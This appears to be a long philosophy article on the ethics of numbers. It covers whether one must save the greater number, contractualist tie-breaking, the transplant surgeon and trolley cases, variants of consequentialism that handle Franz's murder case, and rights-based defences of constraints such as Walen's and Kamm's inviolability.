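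Doggett describes a case that causes trouble for the view that reasons add up. You can save either Fred's life or George's. George needs slightly less medicine, and what is left over would save Helga from losing a finger. Adding the reasons gives you more reason to save George, so it seems that you must. Yet most people would say that you may still save Fred. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm, 2005) defends balancing and tie-breaking against Otsuka. Doggett reports that, in cases like this one, Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to deny Fred his chance of life for so small a benefit. Doggett replies that a finger isn't trivial to Helga, and that someone will die whatever you do. If Helga were going to lose her legs instead, most people would agree that you should save George. So a defender of tie-breaking has to explain how large a loss must be to break a tie, and the worry is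 that people settle this by first deciding whom they want to save.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, writes that the tie-breaking argument has not persuaded its critics. Otsuka's objection seems right as far as it goes. But a contractualist could let a second life count once another person's equal claim has balanced Alan's, and still refuse to combine a million headaches to outweigh a life. "One at a time" would then no longer describe the whole theory.

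### Putting Bob in Alan's place

Another argument for saving the two is meant to avoid adding up lives altogether. Kamm devised it and Iwao Hirose later restated it, as Brooks explains. It compares three outcomes: only Alan survives, only Bob survives, or Bob and Christine both survive.

1. Saving only Alan is as good as saving only Bob.
2. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob.
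3. Therefore, saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Alan.

The first premise rests on *anonymity*, the principle that swapping who occupies which position makes an outcome neither better nor worse. In either case one person lives and two die, and only their identities differ. The second premise rests on the Pareto principle, since saving Christine as well is better for her and worse for nobody. The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good outcomes is also better than the other. The argument doesn't require adding lives together, and the same steps would show that saving fifty-one people is better than saving fifty others.

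Taurek has to reject the first premise. He has no reason to prefer Alan's survival to Bob's, but he doesn't think the two outcomes are equally good. One is better for Alan and the other is better for Bob, and he doesn't accept that either has any value beyond what it is worth to somebody. If the outcomes were equally good, adding Christine's survival to Bob's would make that side better, but Taurek thinks you would be just as free to save Alan as before.

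In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka argues that someone who doesn't count lives can still hold that you must save Bob and Christine rather than Bob alone, because nobody loses by it. Such a person can therefore accept the practical advice in the second premise, though not its claim about better outcomes.

The proof therefore works only if it doesn't matter which people live. Saving Bob and Christine instead of Alan is better for two people but worse for Alan, and the Pareto principle doesn't apply when anybody is worse off. The first premise removes this conflict by putting Bob in Alan's place. That substitution is harmless if all that matters is how many people live and how many die, but Taurek's point is that Bob's survival does nothing to make up for the loss of Alan. So the proof doesn't refute Taurek, though it shows that he must give up a principle most people accept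 about strangers.

Brooks has a different objection, that you can't save only Bob. You can save Alan, or you can save Bob and Christine. This seems weak as an objection to ranking the outcomes, because we can compare outcomes that we can't bring about. But your options may affect what you are permitted to do, as one of Otsuka's examples illustrates. Suppose that a drug can save any one of the three, and that you then find a herb that makes it strong enough to save any two. Someone who doesn't count lives will say that you must now save a pair, and that saving Alan alone would be wrong because you could have saved somebody with him. If it then becomes impossible to save either pair that includes Alan, the same person will say that you may save Alan alone after all.

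Otsuka thinks an act can be wrong and then become permissible only because other options have disappeared, without contradiction, though this looks inconsistent. On his view, saving Alan alone was wrong because you could have helped someone else without making Alan any worse off, and you no longer can. What you may do then depends on the objections people would have, given your options, and doesn't have to follow from a ranking of outcomes. Scanlon's theory has the same feature. A contractualist who wanted to use the anonymity argument would first have to explain why a better outcome gives any individual grounds for an objection.

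### Saving two without counting

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can’t Kant Count?*, defends people who refuse to count lives, but thinks they should usually save the two. He accepts that the supposedly greater value of saving two lives does not defeat your reason to save one, and that you should save a second person along with the first if you can do so with almost no further sacrifice. These two principles seem to leave you free to save the one instead of the two.

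Tenenbaum thinks that it is sometimes permissible to save one person rather than two. In one example, Sam is wading into a pond to rescue a baby called Chris, who has just smiled at her, when a lifeguard phones to say that two babies are drowning in another pond nearby. There isn't time to save all three. Tenenbaum thinks that Sam may carry on and save Chris, but that she should have gone to the two if she had known about both ponds before setting out.

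To explain the difference, he borrows an example from Caspar Hare. Your house is on fire and the firefighters can save either a Fabergé egg or your wedding album. You can't rank them, and adding $100 to the album wouldn't settle the matter. Now suppose the egg and the album are in identical boxes, you have forgotten which is which, and there is a $100 bill beside one box. Clearly you should ask for that box, since each is equally likely to contain the egg and only one comes with the money.

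Tenenbaum thinks strangers in distress are like the boxes. If you know nothing about them, you can't choose Alan because he is Alan. In one direction you can save somebody, who could be anyone, and in the other you can save somebody and one more person. The second option gives you everything the first does and more, so you should save the two. Kamm and Hirose have to assume that it doesn't matter who the people are, whereas Tenenbaum's rescuer doesn't know who they are.

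This is an attractive way to justify saving the greater number without adding lives up, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on what the rescuer knows. A smile at the edge of a pond can apparently change the verdict, though a glimpse of someone in the distance can't. Tenenbaum admits that he has yet to explain what kind of acquaintance is required. A doctor who had chatted with Alan would presumably be free to save him, while a colleague who had seen only three bed numbers would have to save Bob and Christine. It is hard to see how a contractualist could justify that difference to Christine, whose objection is the same whichever doctor is on duty.

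### Why the surgeon still may not operate

If the number of people on each side can break ties, contractualism seems to permit killing Thomson's healthy visitor to save two patients, since he has no more to lose than either of them. The first patient's objection to banning the operation is as strong as the visitor's objection to allowing it. The second patient can then object, as Christine did, that a ban would leave her out of account.

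Other ways of favouring the larger group face the same question. Henning suggests that the people affected by a rescue are entitled to a say in it, and that rescuers should do what those people would decide if each had an equal vote. If everyone votes to be saved, Bob and Christine outvote Alan. (Drawing one ballot at random would give the weighted lottery instead.) But nobody thinks that two patients may vote to have a visitor cut up, so we first need to know which choices may be settled by numbers.

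Scanlon answers that the visitor and the patients were never tied. You have a duty to use the medicine for whoever needs it, and the numbers only affect how you carry out that duty. The visitor's organs are not a supply that you have a duty to use in this way. A prohibition on killing protects him, and the question is whether it should include an exception for surgeons who could save two people.

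Scanlon asks about principles for the general regulation of behaviour, which everyone could rely on as standing guides. People's objections to a principle can therefore include what it would be like to live under it, as well as what they would lose when someone applied it. Under a principle that let surgeons kill visitors for their organs, we would all keep our lives only as long as nobody had a better use for our organs. Patients who need transplants have no matching complaint about a ban on such killing, because the ban leaves them without a cure but doesn't put their bodies at anyone's disposal.

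In *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium by Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon says that moral principles are rarely simple orders. A principle about promises that allowed no exceptions would be too great a burden, and one that let people break promises whenever they liked would defeat the purpose of promising. To assess a possible exception, we ask whether people could reasonably reject the principle with it or without it. The ban on killing has an exception for self-defence, but Scanlon thinks the benefit of saving more people with somebody's organs does not justify another exception.

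Scanlon tests this on a case in which nobody kills anyone. One patient needs a drug that the hospital has in stock, and five others (two would do as well) need organs. If the doctors withhold the drug, the patient will die soon enough for them to use his organs. Everyone Scanlon discussed the case with agreed that the doctors may not withhold it. Yet they may withhold the same drug from the same patient if five others need it themselves. The distinction between killing and letting die can't explain this difference, because in both cases the doctors let him die by withholding the drug.

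Scanlon rejects the doctrine of double effect, on which doctors who withhold a drug because they want the patient's organs intend his death, while doctors who withhold it because they are short of it merely foresee his death. He imagines a commander who asks the prime minister whether a raid on a munitions factory would be permissible, given that it will kill civilians and that their deaths may also weaken support for the war. It would be absurd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on what the commander would intend. It depends on whether the considerations in favour of the raid justify it. On Scanlon's account, other patients' need for a drug is a good reason to withhold it from someone, but their need for his organs is not, whatever the doctors intend.

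Scanlon developed this view in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010) describes the book as an attempt to rethink blame, the grounds of permissibility and the moral relevance of intention. Wołk explains that Scanlon separates whether an act is permissible from its meaning, which is what it expresses about the agent's concern for others. An agent's reasons can make an act callous or insulting without making it impermissible. On this view, we mistake a fault in the doctors' deliberation for what makes their act wrong.

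McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, points out that accepting this view means revising many moral beliefs that have been fairly stable over time and across cultures, because they seem to presuppose that intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. Scanlon can keep many of the verdicts, but he has to find another reason for each. Wołk adds that Scanlon's target is an absolutist form of the doctrine, on which permissibility depends on intention alone. Even if his criticism succeeds, intention could still be one factor among several, and in the symposium Scanlon left open whether it matters in other cases.

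More seriously, the explanation may be circular, because the claim that saving two doesn't justify an exception is very close to the verdict it is meant to explain. The appeal to general regulation is supposed to supply the missing reason, but the patients can make the same appeal. They might say they prefer a small risk of being killed by a surgeon to a larger risk of dying for lack of a kidney. To reject this argument, Scanlon has to hold that control over one's own body counts for more than an equal or somewhat larger chance of survival. Many people would agree, but they would be relying on something close to a right.

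The tram driver is an easier case for contractualists. The men on both tracks can appeal to the same ban on killing, and the driver can't comply with it toward all of them, so their objections are tied. If Scanlon's tie-breaker works, the driver must kill one rather than two. If it doesn't, he might as well toss a coin. The bystander is a harder case because Scanlon counts turning the trolley among the permissible exceptions to the ban on killing, although the man on the side track loses as much as the surgeon's visitor would and his death saves no more people. We can't use the numbers to explain why turning the trolley is an exception and killing the visitor is not.

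## Does every form of consequentialism require killing the one?

A consequentialist who simply counts deaths holds that people must turn trolleys and that surgeons must kill visitors. Unlike Scanlon, this consequentialist doesn't need a reason for permitting the first while forbidding the second.

However, not every consequentialist counts deaths. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) describes act consequentialism as a theory in two parts, which ranks states of affairs from best to worst from an impersonal point of view and requires each agent to bring about the best one he can. People who call themselves consequentialists have changed both parts, and their verdicts differ.

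In Schroeder (2007), *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, Franz can stop Hans and Jens from each murdering somebody, but only by committing a murder himself. Suppose the three possible victims have equally much to lose and Franz's choice has no other effects. A form of consequentialism that counts only deaths then requires Franz to commit the murder, because one death is better than two.

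### Two replies about the surgeon

Critics usually make this point with the surgeon. Their transplant objection is that consequentialism is false because it requires him to cut up a healthy visitor, which would be wrong. Consequentialists have two common replies.

One reply is that killing the visitor would have other effects. Suppose that each of two transplants has a 90 percent chance of working. Operating then saves 1.8 patients on average and kills one visitor, for a gain of 0.8 lives. Suppose also that the killing has a one in a hundred chance of becoming known, and that a hundred people would then die because they were too frightened to see a doctor. The expected loss is one life, which is more than the gain, so the surgeon must not operate. With five patients the gain would be 3.5 lives and would outweigh the same risk, so this reply works best when there are few patients to save.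 The surgeon should also distrust his own calculations, since most people who are convinced that a murder would do good are mistaken.

This reply is probably right about real hospitals, but the imagined case excludes such complications. The reply also seems to give the wrong reason for sparing the visitor, whose main complaint would not be that his death might damage public confidence in medicine.

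The other reply is to accept the verdict and give up the intuition. *What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in a contrived case the right thing to do is to kill a passer-by to save five people, but that real doctors should not do this because the expected consequences would be bad. Consequentialists can also explain why the killing still seems wrong. Murder nearly always does harm, so it is useful for people to recoil from it without calculating, and we can't expect that reaction to disappear in a hypothetical case that rules out the harm.

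That explanation makes the intuition weaker evidence, since we would probably have it whether or not the surgeon may operate in the imagined case, but the explanation isn't evidence that he may. A critic could explain away the thought that more survivors must be better in much the same way, since it also comes largely from ordinary cases, in which saving more people doesn't involve killing anyone.

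### Counting murders as well as deaths

Consequentialists who want to keep the common verdict about the surgeon can change the ranking instead. Schroeder notes that they need only suppose that one murder is worse than two ordinary deaths. Suppose each death has a badness of 1 and a murder adds a further *m*. The total is 1 + *m* if the surgeon operates and 2 if he refuses. He must refuse whenever *m* is greater than 1, or greater than 4 if he has five patients.

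A ranking like this also applies to choices in which the agent wouldn't be killing anyone. If *m* is greater than 4, a police officer who can either prevent one murder or pull five people out of a river has to prevent the murder, and it is hard to believe that the officer should let the five drown.

The change doesn't help Franz because, as Schroeder puts it, nothing is gained by "supposing that murders are worse than murders". If he murders, the total is 1 + *m*, and if he refuses, it is 2(1 + *m*), which is larger whatever *m* is.

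The "utilitarianism of rights" also doesn't require the surgeon to kill the visitor, but it does require Franz to commit the murder. The name comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick contrasted this view, which treats respect for rights as a goal, with his own, which treats rights as *side-constraints*, or limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal.

### Keeping the ranking and changing the duty

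Rule consequentialists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted it. A rule against murder might have an exception for preventing two other murders, but frightened and biased people would have to apply the exception, often on poor information. The exception would also invite threats like the one in Foot's case of the mad murderer. The best rules probably don't include it, so Franz and the surgeon must both refuse.

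This verdict depends on how people would use the exception. If everyone were calm, honest and well informed, the best rules might well require Franz to murder. Critics also ask why Franz should follow a rule when breaking it is stipulated to do more good, and they call doing so "rule worship". Rule consequentialists can answer that their theory never required anyone to maximize the good with each act, but they then need some other reason for choosing rules by their results.

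Scheffler keeps the impersonal ranking but drops the requirement to always do what is best. On his "hybrid" views, each person has an *agent-centred prerogative*, a permission to give his own life and projects more weight than they have in the impersonal ranking. These views include no matching constraint against killing one to save more, so doing what is best is always permissible. If committing a murder would harm Franz enough, perhaps by ruining the rest of his life, he may refuse, but both he and the surgeon are permitted to kill.

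Neither victim has much protection on this view, because each depends on the agent's reluctance. Shelly Kagan and others raised the related objection that if people may give their own interests extra weight and no constraint forbids killing, it seems someone could be free to kill for a large enough inheritance. Scheffler later modified the prerogative to deal with this objection. However, he cared less about defending a hybrid theory than about showing that it is much easier to explain why we needn't always do what is best than to explain why we sometimes mustn't.

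### A separate ranking for each person

Schroeder points out that an impersonal ranking that forbids Franz to commit murder by treating his murder as worse than the other two together would require Hans and Jens both to commit murder if that were the only way to stop him. Schroeder adds that there is nothing special about Franz. If each of the three can stop the other two only by committing a murder himself, the constraint should apply to all of them.

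No single ranking of the usual sort can produce that result. F stands for the outcome in which only Franz murders, HJ for the one in which Hans and Jens do, and so on, and ">" means "is better than".

1. HJ > F, because Franz must not murder to stop the other two.
2. F > FH, because a further murder makes things worse.
3. So HJ > FH.
4. FH > J, because Jens must not murder to stop the other two.
5. J > HJ, because a further murder makes things worse.
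6. So FH > HJ, which contradicts line 3.

Agent-relative consequentialists avoid the contradiction by giving each person a separate ranking. HJ is better than F relative to Franz, while FH is better than J relative to Jens. (Kieran Setiya keeps a single ranking by arguing that even onlookers should prefer that Franz refuse, though Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, object that he fails to capture some features of constraints.)

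In the simplest agent-relative theory, each person should above all minimize his own killings. That forbids Franz's murder and the surgeon's operation. But it also requires the bomber who has changed his mind to kill a third person.

Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defends a version of consequentialism that does not require killing the one. He holds that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a prospect that the agent ought to prefer. An act's prospect consists of the ways things might turn out if the agent performs it, and their probabilities. Portmore thinks each of us ought generally to prefer not treating anyone merely as a means, even when doing so would reduce the number of murders. On his view, Franz must not murder one person to stop two murders, but he should do so if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of murders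 by others or dozens of future murders by himself.

On this view, the bomber should minimize the number of times he treats people merely as means. If he treated his two original victims that way, he did so when he planted the bomb, and he can't undo that. Shooting someone and putting the body over the bomb would add another instance, so he must not do it.

Portmore says something similar about a variation on Emet's case of the injured patients. You have poisoned Valentino, and Yasmin has poisoned Vladimir and Vasily. You have enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. Someone who wanted above all to commit as few murders as possible would save Valentino. Portmore can say that you should save the two, because giving them the antidote doesn't use anybody.

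These verdicts are better than the simpler theory's. But the ban on using people doesn't cover every killing that seems wrong. In Foot's hospital gas example, making the gas kills the patient in the next room as a side effect, without using him. To forbid making it, Portmore would have to give agents a further aim.

Portmore's "Kantsequentialism" is an exception to the usual contrast between consequentialism and Kant. It isn't anti-Kantian even in the minimal sense, because its verdict about Franz is based on the ban on using people merely as means. But Portmore rejects Kant's claim that a person's worth can never be traded against anything else, because he thinks it would forbid using one person to save billions.

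Christopher Howard, in *Consequentialists Must Kill* (2021), finds agent-relative consequentialism self-indulgent, because it seems to explain the wrongness of killing by the agent's wish to keep his own hands clean. Portmore replies that his explanation begins with the victim. On his account, we owe persons respect because they have a certain kind of value. We therefore ought to aim not to treat them merely as means, and that aim affects which prospects we ought to prefer. Hammerton, in *Constraints without tears for consequentialists* (2025), also defends the theory, arguing that Christopher Howard's objection relies on intuitions that come from misunderstanding its structure.

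| Theory | The surgeon with two patients | Franz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act consequentialism that counts deaths | Must kill | Must kill |
| Utilitarianism of rights | Must not kill | Must kill |
| Rule consequentialism | Probably must not kill | Probably must not kill |
| Hybrid view with a prerogative | May kill, and may refuse if killing would cost him enough | May kill, and may refuse if killing would cost him enough |
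| Agent-relative consequentialism | Must not kill | Must not kill |

### One ranking with private outcomes

Nathan Robert Howard (not Christopher Howard) thinks consequentialists can forbid all three murders without giving everyone a separate ranking. His *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* starts from the common view that people should do what has the best *expected* outcome, given how things look to them.

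His main example is Lois Lane, who has enough battery for one phone call before aliens destroy the world. She can ring Superman or her colleague Clark Kent, and doesn't know that they are the same man. She values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, and is 99 percent sure that whoever she rings will come. Ringing Superman has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, and ringing Clark has one of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. She should obviously ring Superman, although the same man will come either way. The rest of the argument can be put in four steps:

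1. Two expected outcomes can differ in value even though they represent the same event, because the agent thinks of the event in different ways.
2. Thinking of an act as *mine* is one such way. I might see a person in a mirror and fail to realize that it is me.
3. Only Franz can think of Franz's murder as "my murder". The outcome "I murder", as Franz thinks of it, is therefore private to him, and it is never among the outcomes that Hans or Jens is choosing between.
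4. A single ranking, the same for everybody, can therefore place every outcome of the form "I murder" below every outcome in which two other people murder.

With this ranking, Franz, Hans and Jens must all refuse. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise. Line 1 now concerns "I murder" while line 2 concerns "Franz murders", so line 3 no longer follows from them.

This seems to work as a proof of consistency. Howard says he hasn't justified the ranking, only shown that a consequentialist could adopt it. A utilitarian who ranks expected outcomes by well-being will still tell Franz to murder. Anyone who adopts Howard's ranking must also deny that two killings are always worse than one. Howard accepts this, and points out that the principle that they are always worse would by itself rule out a constraint. He can still say that adding a killing to those that will happen anyway makes things worse.

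The Lois Lane example gives less support to the ranking. Lois values her two outcomes differently because she doesn't know who Clark is, and if she found out, she would stop caring which number she rang. Franz already knows that the murder he thinks of as his own is the same event that an onlooker would describe as a murder by Franz. Howard replies that, unless Franz is confused about who he is, "Franz murders" isn't one of his outcomes, so he never has to give one known event two values. This reply avoids the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why "I murder" should be so bad.

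Howard also considers the objection that two outcomes cannot differ in value if they represent the same state of affairs. He compares them to two paintings of the same landscape, one beautiful and one ugly, which shows how such a difference is possible. But Franz is deciding whether someone dies, and it would be strange for him to care more about his mental picture than about what it depicts.

What makes the ranking agent-neutral is also open to question. Howard compares agents to diners who share a standard of good food but have different menus. Agent-relative consequentialists give people different standards of value, while he gives them different outcomes to judge by the same standard. He admits that the two approaches are formally close. In ordinary consequentialism, though, if something is bad, anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so. The special badness of "I murder" gives Hans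 no reason to stop Franz, even if he easily could. Howard says that everyone has a reason to disvalue the outcome but only Franz can act on it, which in practice looks very much like an agent-relative value. For the same reason, a policy-maker deciding which murders to prevent can't include this badness in the total. Howard responds, fairly, that this is true of constraints in general.

The argument as stated also leaves out time. If the two murders Franz could prevent were his own future murders, all the outcomes would have the form "I murder". Howard sets this problem aside, but suggests that thoughts about what I do *now* could be treated the same way.

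### What the adjusted theories give up

Schroeder argues that agent-relative consequentialists give up the idea that made consequentialism attractive, that it is always permissible to do what will have the best outcome. They replace "best" with "best relative to the agent", but it is unclear what that means. It can't mean best *for* the agent, since obeying a constraint may be bad for him. If it means best from his point of view, Franz's point of view must be mistaken, because the murder he would commit isn't really worse than two others. If it is only a technical term defined by the theory, Schroeder says, we might as well tell people to bring about what is most "orange-relative-to" them.

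He adds that the theory isn't simple either. A traditional deontologist has one list of forbidden acts, whereas an agent-relative consequentialist needs a list for each person and then has to explain why the lists are so similar.

Portmore answers the question of meaning by ranking prospects according to what the agent ought to prefer. Plausibly, we should sometimes prefer an outcome that is slightly worse impersonally, as when a parent wants her own child saved. Portmore also claims that his view is simpler, since everybody should accept that people ought to have certain aims and, other things being equal, ought to do what best achieves them. If those two claims already give the right verdicts, we don't need to add constraints. But it isn't obvious how we could know that Franz ought to prefer two murders by others to one of his own, unless we already thought it would be wrong for him to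 commit that one.

Muñoz objects to these theories even when they use a single ranking. He argues that if acting is just producing outcomes, it seems impossible for an act with the best outcome to be wrong. On this view, killing someone and letting someone die differ morally only through their effects, so a consequentialist who says that killing is bad in itself has given up the view. And if there is more to an act than what it produces, an act with the best outcome could be wrong, for example because it violates a right.

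Schuessler (2020) argues in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* that a consequentialist theory could match all of a deontologist's verdicts and still misrepresent the reasons for them. He compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the stars as well as its sun-centred rival did until the seventeenth century but wasn't an equally good account of the heavens. Schuessler holds that one person's truthfulness is worth as much as another's, but that each of us is accountable mainly for our own. By the same reasoning, Franz's murder is no worse than Hans's or Jens's, but he isn't accountable for failing to stop theirs by committing one.

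Whether the adjusted theories still count as consequentialist depends on the definition. Scheffler's definition excludes agent-relative theories because it requires an impersonal ranking. But a definition that requires everyone to have the same aims may exclude too much. McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology*, say that the standard way of separating deontology from consequentialism must be modified to count indirect theories, such as rule consequentialism, as consequentialist. Portmore uses "consequentialism" as a family name for theories that resemble classical utilitarianism, and he thinks the important resemblance is that the rightness of acts depends on a ranking of their prospects.

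Portmore's theory passes that test, but its ranking depends on what we owe to persons. He concedes that there is no straightforward answer to whether the right or the good comes first in his theory. A rights theorist could accept most of his explanation of why Franz must not kill and still ask why it needs a ranking.

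## Can a right not to be killed forbid killing one to prevent two killings?

Suppose Hans and Jens are about to kill Jim and Susan, and Franz can prevent this only by killing Joe. A rights theorist does not need to rank outcomes to explain why Franz must not kill Joe. Joe has a right not to be killed, and he has not waived it.

Jim and Susan have the same right, which creates a problem. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, states it for one killing against two: if the right matters so much, why should Franz let others violate it twice when he could limit the violations to one?

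### Why reducing the number of killings looks rational

Nozick raised this problem for his own theory. If it is so important that nobody violates a constraint, he asked, why isn't the goal to have as few violations as possible? That goal would lead to the utilitarianism of rights, under which Franz should kill Joe.

Scheffler traces the puzzle to an ordinary idea that he calls maximizing rationality. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the first. People reason this way about money and health, so the puzzle can trouble someone who has never been tempted by consequentialism.

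Foot thought that consequentialists create the puzzle by assuming that we can always call one state of affairs better than another. In her view, "better state of affairs" may have no clear meaning outside their theory when an unjust act would produce the outcome. Scheffler replies that the puzzle arises without that phrase, because fewer killings will occur if Franz kills Joe, and it would be morally preferable for nobody to commit such killings.

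A rights theorist might answer that morality gives each of us only the goal of not killing anyone ourselves. Egoism has the same structure. It tells each person to pursue his own advantage even if fewer people then achieve theirs, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Scheffler doesn't think rights theorists can use the same defense, because they need to explain why Franz must not kill Joe even when it would benefit Franz. The explanation is presumably that the killing is objectionable from a point of view wider than Franz's own, and from that point of view two killings seem more objectionable than one.

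The badness of killing doesn't explain why killing one to prevent two killings is forbidden, either. Killing Joe may end the only life he has, treat him as a means and corrupt the relationship between killer and victim, but in Scheffler's version of the case, the same is equally true of the killings the agent could prevent.

### Rights against particular people

Perhaps Franz should refuse because he is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't for what Hans and Jens do. Most people believe something like this. Scheffler objects that it repeats the constraint instead of supporting it, because it doesn't explain why Franz's responsibility for his own acts should outweigh the good of preventing two killings. A special concern with one's own killings would also imply that the bomber who has changed his mind should kill a third person.

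*Doing, Allowing, and Disabling* (Walen 1995) gives a better version of this answer. Walen thinks the paradox arises because people talk about a "right to life" without saying whom the right is against. If Joe, Jim and Susan each simply have a right to life, two rights seem to outweigh one. But Joe has a claim against Franz not to be killed by him. Jim and Susan have the same claim, and Franz will respect it whatever he decides about Joe, because he isn't going to kill them. They need Franz to rescue them, and a claim to aid is weaker than a claim against harm. Franz is therefore choosing between killing one person and letting two die.

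On this view, murders don't have to be worse than other deaths. Walen imagines a choice between saving two people who have fallen into the water by accident and saving one person whom an attacker is drowning, and feels a strong pull toward saving the two. The view also avoids an awkward result for consequentialists who give murders extra weight, which is that a police officer might have to prevent one murder and let five people drown.

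Walen's solution depends on claims against harm being much stronger than claims to aid, which he defends by appeal to personal autonomy. Suppose two people each invest $1,000 on equally sound advice, and one gains $500 while the other loses $500. The loser can't demand the winner's profit to make up for his bad luck. Walen argues that, similarly, people with authority over their own lives must bear their own misfortunes. If Jim's claim to aid were as strong as Joe's claim against harm, this would in effect pool everyone's welfare, as if we did not each have a life of our own.

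The comparison with investment is only partly convincing. Jim did not choose to risk meeting a murderer the way an investor chooses to risk money, and many people think the lucky owe the unlucky a good deal, for instance through taxes. But Joe would have little authority over his life if others could end it whenever two people would benefit. Scanlon gave much the same reason why patients may not have a visitor's organs.

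A consequentialist can reply that Jim and Susan also need security to run their own lives, so we should give that security to as many people as possible. Walen answers that rights protect people's authority over their own lives, and that nobody may pursue security for some by taking that authority from others. This answer is coherent, but it doesn't explain why authority over one's life isn't itself a goal to promote.

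### Separate lives

Nozick's own defence of constraints begins with the way people treat their own interests. We go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and the person who suffers also benefits. Nozick argues that society cannot accept Joe's death for a greater benefit in the same way, because no social being undergoes the loss and enjoys the gain. Joe loses the only life he has, and the benefit goes to Jim and Susan.

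Scheffler agrees that nobody compensates Joe, but nobody compensates Jim or Susan either if Franz refuses. All three have separate lives, and at least one of them will die without compensation. So the separateness of persons gives Franz no obvious reason to prefer two uncompensated deaths to one.

If the separateness of persons also means that different people's losses don't add up, as contractualists think, Joe's possible loss ties with Jim's, and Susan's makes no difference. But a tie would at most show that Franz doesn't have to kill Joe, not that he is forbidden to.

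*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) also identifies a gap in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where the argument slides between "to some extent" and "entirely". The separateness of persons might limit how much we may impose on one person for the sake of others without ruling it out completely. Such a limit could forbid taking Joe's life to cure two headaches but permit taking it to save two lives.

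Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative doesn't fill the gap by itself. It seems strange that Franz may take Joe's life if Joe may refuse to give it up for Jim and Susan, but Scheffler argues that his hybrid views can consistently accept the prerogative without the constraint. Even if Joe needn't serve the overall good by giving up his life, it doesn't follow that Franz must not serve it by killing him. To reach that conclusion, we need to add that Joe's permission to keep his life gives others a duty to let him keep it, which is the right we were trying to explain.

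### A status that nobody can take away

Scheffler concludes from these failures that a rights theorist can't defend a constraint by pointing to some feature of the victims, because all the victims will have it. Kamm proposes inviolability as a feature that escapes this objection.

Inviolability, the protection against being killed even to prevent more killings, depends on what others may do to a person, not on what they actually do. If Hans murders Jim, he does something forbidden, so Jim's inviolability is unaffected. But if morality permitted Franz to kill Joe, everyone would be less inviolable. A review of Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* explains this with a case in which an agent could violate Joe's rights to protect Jim and Susan from similar violations. Under principles that allow this, all three have a lower moral status, because others may sacrifice any of them to protect more people. Under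 Kamm's principles, Jim and Susan share Joe's higher status, though those principles leave them unprotected from their attackers.

Franz therefore can't preserve more inviolability by killing Joe. Hans and Jens threaten two lives, but they can't change what morality permits. *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (Kamm, 1992) connects restrictions on harming some people to aid others with the idea of the person as an end in itself, so this defence of rights is hardly anti-Kantian.

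Inviolability may be too close to what it is supposed to explain, since calling Joe inviolable in this sense largely means that Franz may not kill him. Kamm adds that creatures with this status are more important, and that the status expresses their worth. But even if it would be pleasant to be so important, it might not be true that we are. McNaughton and Rawling challenge defences of constraints that rest on value in this way, including Kamm's. They prefer W. D. Ross's traditional approach, which treats what is right as independent of what is good.

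Kamm's method makes this less damaging. In an interview that Voorhoeve (2009) published as *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, Kamm says she starts with judgements about particular cases and generally keeps to common moral opinion. Someone who already thinks that Franz must not kill Joe may find that inviolability makes sense of that judgement, but the idea helps someone who doubts the judgement much less.

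Shelly Kagan objects that inviolability isn't the only kind of status. If Franz may kill Joe to save Jim and Susan, people become less inviolable but more "saveable", because others may do more to save them. Jim and Susan might reasonably ask why it honours them that nobody may kill Joe for their sake. If the permission to kill lowers everyone's status in one respect and raises it in another, we can't infer that it makes people less important overall.

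Kamm replies that the two kinds of status are not equally important. Under a rule that permits the killing, others may also kill the people Franz saves if doing so would save a larger number. In her view, the rule makes it easier to save people by making them matter less. This explains what she thinks is lost, but it doesn't show that the loss is larger than the gain. Kagan can say that people also matter less if others must let them die when they could be saved.

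A defender of inviolability does better to ask which status fits the kind of creatures we are than which would make us most important. People form plans and direct their own lives, so it is fitting for them to control what others do to their bodies. Michael Otsuka has argued that this control should also include the authority to defend oneself, perhaps even by harming innocent third parties. If so, giving Jim more control over his own life could make Joe less inviolable. But Jim's control over his own body doesn't seem to include control over Joe's. The argument from fit is therefore more promising than a comparison of total importance, although it relies on something like Walen's appeal to autonomy.

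### What should onlookers hope for?

Bruns distinguishes versions of the paradox about goals, concern, preferences and value. Walen and Kamm mainly explain why Franz need not adopt the goal of minimizing killings. This leaves open what the rest of us should prefer, for example whether someone who is watching Franz on a screen and can't intervene should hope that he kills Joe.

In *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), Kieran Setiya says that, according to common-sense morality, you should hope Franz doesn't kill one person to prevent two killings. If it would be wrong for you to harm one person in a way that benefits others, in general you shouldn't want anybody else to do it either. This preference is agent-neutral, so Franz and a stranger should share it.

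Setiya infers that consequentialists don't have to kill. He defines consequentialism by two claims, which *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) quotes. The first is that you should perform one of the available actions whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest. The second is that what you should prefer depends only on descriptions that don't refer to you as "me". If everybody should prefer that Franz refuse, a theory can include both claims and imply that he should refuse. The post objects that the definition is both too strong and too weak, but Setiya's claim about preferences matters whatever we call the theory.

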